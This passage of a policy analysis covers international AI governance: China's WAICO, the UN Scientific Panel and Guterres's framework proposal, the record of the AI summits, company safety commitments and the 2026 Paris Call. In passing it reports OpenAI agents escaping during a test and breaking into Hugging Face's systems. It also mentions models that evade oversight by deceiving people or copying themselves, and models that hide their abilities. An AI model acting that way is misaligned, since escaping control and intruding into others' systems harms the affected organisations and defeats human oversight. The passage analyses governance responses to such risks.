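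Founding a separate organization with its headquarters in Shanghai is odd for a government that favours the UN. Beijing can answer that WAICO gives practical help, leaves rule-making to the UN, and has kept admitting new members. But an organization's host country and main sponsor usually has considerable influence over its staff and priorities, more than China could expect to have over UN bodies in Geneva or New York.

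Experts at the Brookings discussion doubted that WAICO would do much, noting that it had no Western members and few African ones. Some saw it as more about appearances than clear commitments. The experts also thought that China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI. It had 24 signatories by late June 2026. Experts at the same discussion feared that the two organizations together would make AI governance look like a choice between Washington and Beijing. Kazakhstan avoided that choice by joining both within a month.

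### Guterres's call for a global framework

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses so they could learn from one another (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

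The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify its risks. He said people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments hold the makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

AI oversight could be modeled on the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that sets standards and audits how well each government supervises its own airlines, rather than inspecting each airline itself. A similar body for AI could check whether Washington and Beijing make their companies test models and report any that escape. It would not need to see the models' code, which would protect trade secrets. Washington would still object to foreign officials grading its supervision, especially since its June 2026 order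 lets developers refuse to give the government early access to their models.

Guterres's proposal goes much further than the Panel or the Dialogue, and it is the kind of step the United States said it feared when it voted against the Panel's members. The General Assembly could adopt a framework by a large majority despite American opposition, but American companies would not have to follow it. The Security Council can bind states, but China and the United States each have a veto there.

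The timetable is tight, and Guterres will not be in office to defend it because his term ends on 31 December 2026. However, diplomats could use the consultations already planned for the 2027 Dialogue to draft a short, non-binding framework. The resolution of August 2025 instructs the Dialogue's co-chairs to consult governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas", which will then go to the review of the Compact.

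Non-binding texts can have real effects. Geopolitechs gives the example of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. They are not legally binding, but several countries have since written them into law and many companies have written them into contracts. A framework on AI might spread in the same way, with buyers requiring their suppliers to follow it. But the human rights principles took years to spread, and the process depends on companies that care about their reputation. It would do little about a developer who releases a dangerous open model and doesn't mind the criticism.

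### Which UN bodies could take up the practical proposals

The Panel, which writes yearly reviews, and the Dialogue, which meets for two days a year, are badly suited to urgent incident reports. A better place to start is the UN's directory of officials whom governments can contact about cyber incidents. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs opened it in May 2024, and more than 100 countries have joined. Governments could easily add a contact for escaped AI agents. This would help a country like Laos, whose officials may not know whom to call when an American or Chinese agent appears on a local server, but it would not replace a direct channel between Washington and Beijing.

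A duty to report would need a treaty. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention at the International Atomic Energy Agency that requires them to warn one another of nuclear accidents whose radiation may cross borders. Both China and the United States later joined it. The recent disaster pushed governments to act, and they already had an agency with specialist staff. So far, AI has had no comparable disaster and has no comparable agency.

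Writing shared definitions would suit the Panel better. It could publish a brief that compares Chinese, American and other meanings of "loss of control" and recommends a common one for research. Because the Panel's work is non-prescriptive, governments could use the definition without committing to anything. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications standards, could also write definitions, but American officials would probably be suspicious because Chinese companies have promoted facial recognition standards there. If the United States refused to use any UN definition, engineers from both countries could still agree on terms at the International Organization for Standardization, which is outside the UN and whose AI committee has an American secretariat.

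The UN runs many AI programmes, but few would suit exchanges between specialists in frontier AI. An official from UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, counted 623 AI capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Only 87 involved more than one body. These programmes can teach a regulator in Togo how to question a company that sells AI to hospitals. American and Chinese engineers who want to compare ways of detecting when a model hides its abilities would do better in the Panel's working groups, which may consult outside experts informally, or in a bilateral meeting.

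Climate work could rely more on existing UN programmes. The World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, already has a policy that members share core weather data freely. It could ask China for readings from more of its stations and help poorer countries test Chinese and American forecasting models side by side. The UN Environment Programme, which already sends out alerts about methane leaks, could do the same for AI that finds the leaks. The United States is leaving the UN climate convention, so both projects would have a better chance if these agencies ran them as technical services, separate from the climate negotiations.

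## Proposals to work through the AI summits

China and the United States have taken part in all four AI summits but have endorsed the same main declaration only twice. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, they agreed that the most capable models could cause "catastrophic" harm. The declaration they both endorsed in New Delhi in February 2026 does not contain the word "risk". About three times as many countries endorsed it as had endorsed the Bletchley declaration.

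### What each government signed

| Summit | China | United States | Dangers in the main declaration | Reason for not signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Agreed | Agreed | Misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation | – |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Attended but did not sign | Signed | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | China seems to have given none |
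| Paris, February 2025 | Signed | Attended but did not sign | False information, market concentration, gaps between countries | US: no formal reason, but objections to heavy regulation. UK: too little on national security |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | None beyond "security aspects" | – |
| Geneva, June 2027 | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet written | – |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) is still the strongest statement on extreme risk that the Chinese and US governments have both accepted at a summit. The 28 countries and the European Union that endorsed it distinguished deliberate misuse from "unintended issues of control", and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed that each country might classify risks according to its "national circumstances", which made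 the text easier for both governments to accept.

A smaller group met the next day to discuss testing new models. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) lists ten countries as participants, including the United States, along with the EU and companies such as OpenAI and Google. China is not on the list, because the British hosts limited the session to countries they considered like-minded.

The same ten countries and the EU issued the leaders' declaration in Seoul. In *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), they promised to promote "democratic values" and supported a code of conduct that the G7 countries had written without China. Ministers from a wider group met a day later, and this time China attended. According to *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (UK government), 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement, but China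 did not. The signatories warned of models that could help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves.

China's refusal is hard to explain by disagreement over the risks alone, since TC260 described many of the same dangers four months later. Beijing may have objected to joining a process after a smaller group had already settled its main texts.

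The two governments reversed positions at the Paris summit. China was among 58 countries that signed the final statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission, and ThePrint reports that the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and warned other countries against technology deals with authoritarian governments. The British government's complaint was nearly the opposite: it said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security.

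The Paris statement, as published on the Prime Minister of Canada's website, supports part of the British complaint. Its six priorities concern access to AI, trustworthiness, innovation, jobs, the environment and international coordination. The signatories praised the work at Bletchley and Seoul but did not mention thresholds for severe risks, although ministers in Seoul had wanted proposals for such thresholds ready by the Paris meeting.

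The United States accepted the New Delhi declaration in the same week that Kratsios rejected centralised control of AI at the summit. The two positions are compatible because the declaration centralises nothing. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) supports "industry-led voluntary measures" and describes nearly every new initiative as voluntary. It also refers to "security" but never to "safety", which suited a US administration that avoids the word "safety". A Chinese reader would hardly notice the change, because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both.

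Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its priorities are prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, 2026). This puts safety back on the agenda, though the phrase refers to how people use AI rather than how companies build it. The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of preparations (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

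### From catastrophe to investment

The word "risk", in one form or another, appears 18 times in the Bletchley declaration, once in the Paris statement, and not at all in the New Delhi declaration. Word counts are crude, but these match what the texts cover.

Many people welcomed the change. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, approved of a "decisive shift" in New Delhi from theoretical hazards to spreading the benefits of AI. The declaration also has broader support than the earlier texts, with the backing of 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Countries such as Nepal and Mozambique, which signed neither the Bletchley nor the Paris text, now have some connection to the summits. Their governments have little reason to send a minister to a meeting about how American and Chinese laboratories should test models. If they attend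 to gain access to AI, they may later help to enforce safety rules.

Critics can argue that the organisers got these signatures by removing anything a government might refuse. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), whose headline credits the summit with a $200 billion boost, called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

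The critics have the better case so far. No summit has yet turned broad support into a safety rule, and the hazards were less theoretical than they seemed in February, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems five months later. But broad support alone did not cause safety to be left out. The Bletchley declaration covers development, health and climate as well as catastrophic harm, and Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia accepted it alongside China and the United States. A host that wants to address both development and safety can therefore include both in the text.

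### The scientific report and the company commitments

The summits have no permanent staff, but some of the work they started has continued between meetings. The *International AI Safety Report* came out in an interim version before the Seoul summit and in full editions before the Paris and New Delhi summits. The United States and the other signatories in Seoul resolved to support future editions, but China, which had not signed, nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition and the United States did not.

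Companies made their most important promises in Seoul. According to *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (UK government), 16 developers agreed that before the Paris summit they would publish frameworks explaining how they would measure severe risks and what level they would consider "intolerable". If they could not keep a model's risks below that level, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

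Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese company in the original group. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI joined a few days before the Paris summit, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. Three of the 20 companies were then Chinese. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI did not join.

The deadline seems to have had some effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks in February 2025, close to the Paris summit. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs before Seoul, so the commitments did not prompt those. Later that year METR, an American nonprofit that tests models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, which left eight signatories without one, including all three Chinese companies. Z.ai still had not published a policy when it released GLM-5.2 in 2026.

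Companies can also publish a framework without following it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise because people could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for weeks before the company published details of its safety tests. Earlier, at Bletchley, four leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not yet given Britain's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Several American developers now regularly use outside testers.

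No summit host can punish a company for ignoring its promise. The deadline worked best on large Western companies that expected journalists, lawmakers and governments to check whether they met it. Z.ai faced much less of this pressure at home.

### The network of safety institutes

China and the United States agreed at Bletchley to support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety, but the network of government institutes that grew out of the summits does not include China.

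The network grew out of the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (South Korea's presidential office, 2024), in which the same ten countries and the EU that met at leaders' level in Seoul agreed to coordinate their work on the science of AI safety. It started in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (2026).

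In December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes. The new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay. It also describes the work accurately, since the members compare ways of testing models and try to agree on what makes a test reliable. In their first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model, partly to learn how differences in method affect results.

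China's nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, introduced itself to foreign officials and researchers at a side event of the Paris summit, but it has not joined the network. Joining would be difficult because members would hesitate to describe unpublished tests in front of Chinese institutions, and because the association has no power over Chinese companies.

A looser connection would avoid most of these problems. The network met in San Diego in 2025 and Seoul in 2026 alongside large machine-learning conferences, which many Chinese researchers attend anyway. It could hold one open session there on published methods and keep its other sessions closed. The Chinese association could then run a test presented there on an open-weight model and bring its results the following year.

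### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron held a smaller meeting on the dangers of frontier AI, separate from the main summit series. Its declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, again covers risks that had been dropped from the New Delhi text, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

The published lists of signatories differ. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, along with ten companies. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), dated a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one company, Japan's Sakana AI. The declaration was open to new endorsements, which probably explains the additional countries but not the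 missing company.

Neither China nor the United States is on either list. Bessent took part in the meeting, while the French presidency's account, *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (Élysée, 2026), mentions no Chinese official. Neither government seems to have explained its absence. The likely difficulty for Washington is a promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities, because Trump's June order leaves testing voluntary. Beijing has reason to be cautious because it objects to small groups writing rules for everyone else.

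Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not, and neither did any Chinese company. The developers that signed promised to have a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This promise goes beyond most existing rules and would have applied to the OpenAI agents that escaped during a test. The developers also promised to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

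Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA complains the declaration is too weak, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The section on incidents is particularly weak because the signatories recognise the value of sharing timely warnings but agree only to explore "whether" a new mechanism for doing so would help.

The missing signatures matter most for open models, since many of the best are Chinese. The signatories acknowledge the risk that people will remove the safeguards from downloaded models, but a promise by Microsoft and Mistral covers only a small part of the problem.

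### How the summits could help US–China talks

The simplest proposal is for the two governments to schedule their own dialogue around the Geneva summit. Officials and technical experts from both countries are likely to be there, and Geneva hosted the two governments' first AI talks in 2024. They could meet for a day before or after the summit without the other participants' agreement. A fixed date would help because there is still no account of the dialogue's November 2026 session. However, a public dispute at the summit could spoil the private talks.

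The two governments could also adopt useful parts of the Paris Call without signing it. Its signatories want to agree on how to classify incidents. If Washington and Beijing used those categories in their incident channel, a Canadian or Japanese official who received a warning about an escaped AI agent would understand it the same way American and Chinese officials do. The categories would have to come from technical staff and carry no political label, because neither government is likely to adopt anything it sees as the other's project or France's.

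The summits could also seek a new round of company commitments that includes DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Zeng Yi, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, argued in Seoul that companies should share what they learn from assessing risks and that their thresholds should be compatible. Chinese companies could sign without their government signing first, as Zhipu did in 2024. Zhipu's case also showed that a signature is not enough, so a new commitment should set a publication date and name someone to check that companies comply. American companies that have signed the Paris Call have a commercial interest in this because they now bear costs that their Chinese rivals do not.

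Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). China and the United States are both members, and G20 officials meet many times a year, whereas an AI summit lasts a few days. At the G20, AI standards would compete with trade and debt for leaders' attention. The United States would also have to change its position, since it asked this year's G20 to leave AI governance alone.

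### Summits and the United Nations

| | AI summits | United Nations |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | An interim scientific report about six months after Bletchley | A preliminary report about 21 months after governments decided to create the Scientific Panel |
| Membership | The host invites governments and companies, and both can sign | Every member state has a seat; companies can join the Global Dialogue |
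| Authority | Non-binding declarations, with nobody assigned to check them | Non-binding Assembly resolutions; the Security Council can bind states, subject to vetoes |
| Continuity | Each host chooses a new theme | A mandate that lasts until governments review it |

Summits are faster than the UN mainly because a host can start with those who are willing. The Paris Call needed only a few governments and companies to agree, whereas the whole UN membership had to settle the rules for the Panel and the Dialogue. But governments can also drop a subject more easily at summits. In Paris, nobody had to explain what had happened to the risk thresholds planned in Seoul. At the UN, the Dialogue's co-chairs have to report on what governments agree on, which makes it harder to drop an unfinished subject.

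In a speech, Guterres presented the UN as the inclusive place to share the benefits of AI. The New Delhi summit weakens this argument somewhat, since 87 countries endorsed its declaration. But they took part at India's invitation, and a future host could exclude any of them, as Britain excluded China from the second day of the Bletchley summit.

The strongest reason to keep the summits is that companies take part in them. UN resolutions are addressed to states, but the people who can shut down an escaped agent fastest usually work for its developer. Developers made promises in their own names in Seoul and under the Paris Call.

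Beijing and Washington disagree about the UN's role, but each has endorsed the main declaration at three of the four summits, so the summits are more acceptable to both than their speeches about global governance suggest. Diplomats could use both routes in 2027, because the UN's Global Dialogue meets in New York in May, a month before the Geneva summit. Governments could discuss a standard form for incident reports in New York, where every country can take part, and then use the Geneva summit to ask American and Chinese companies to start using it.
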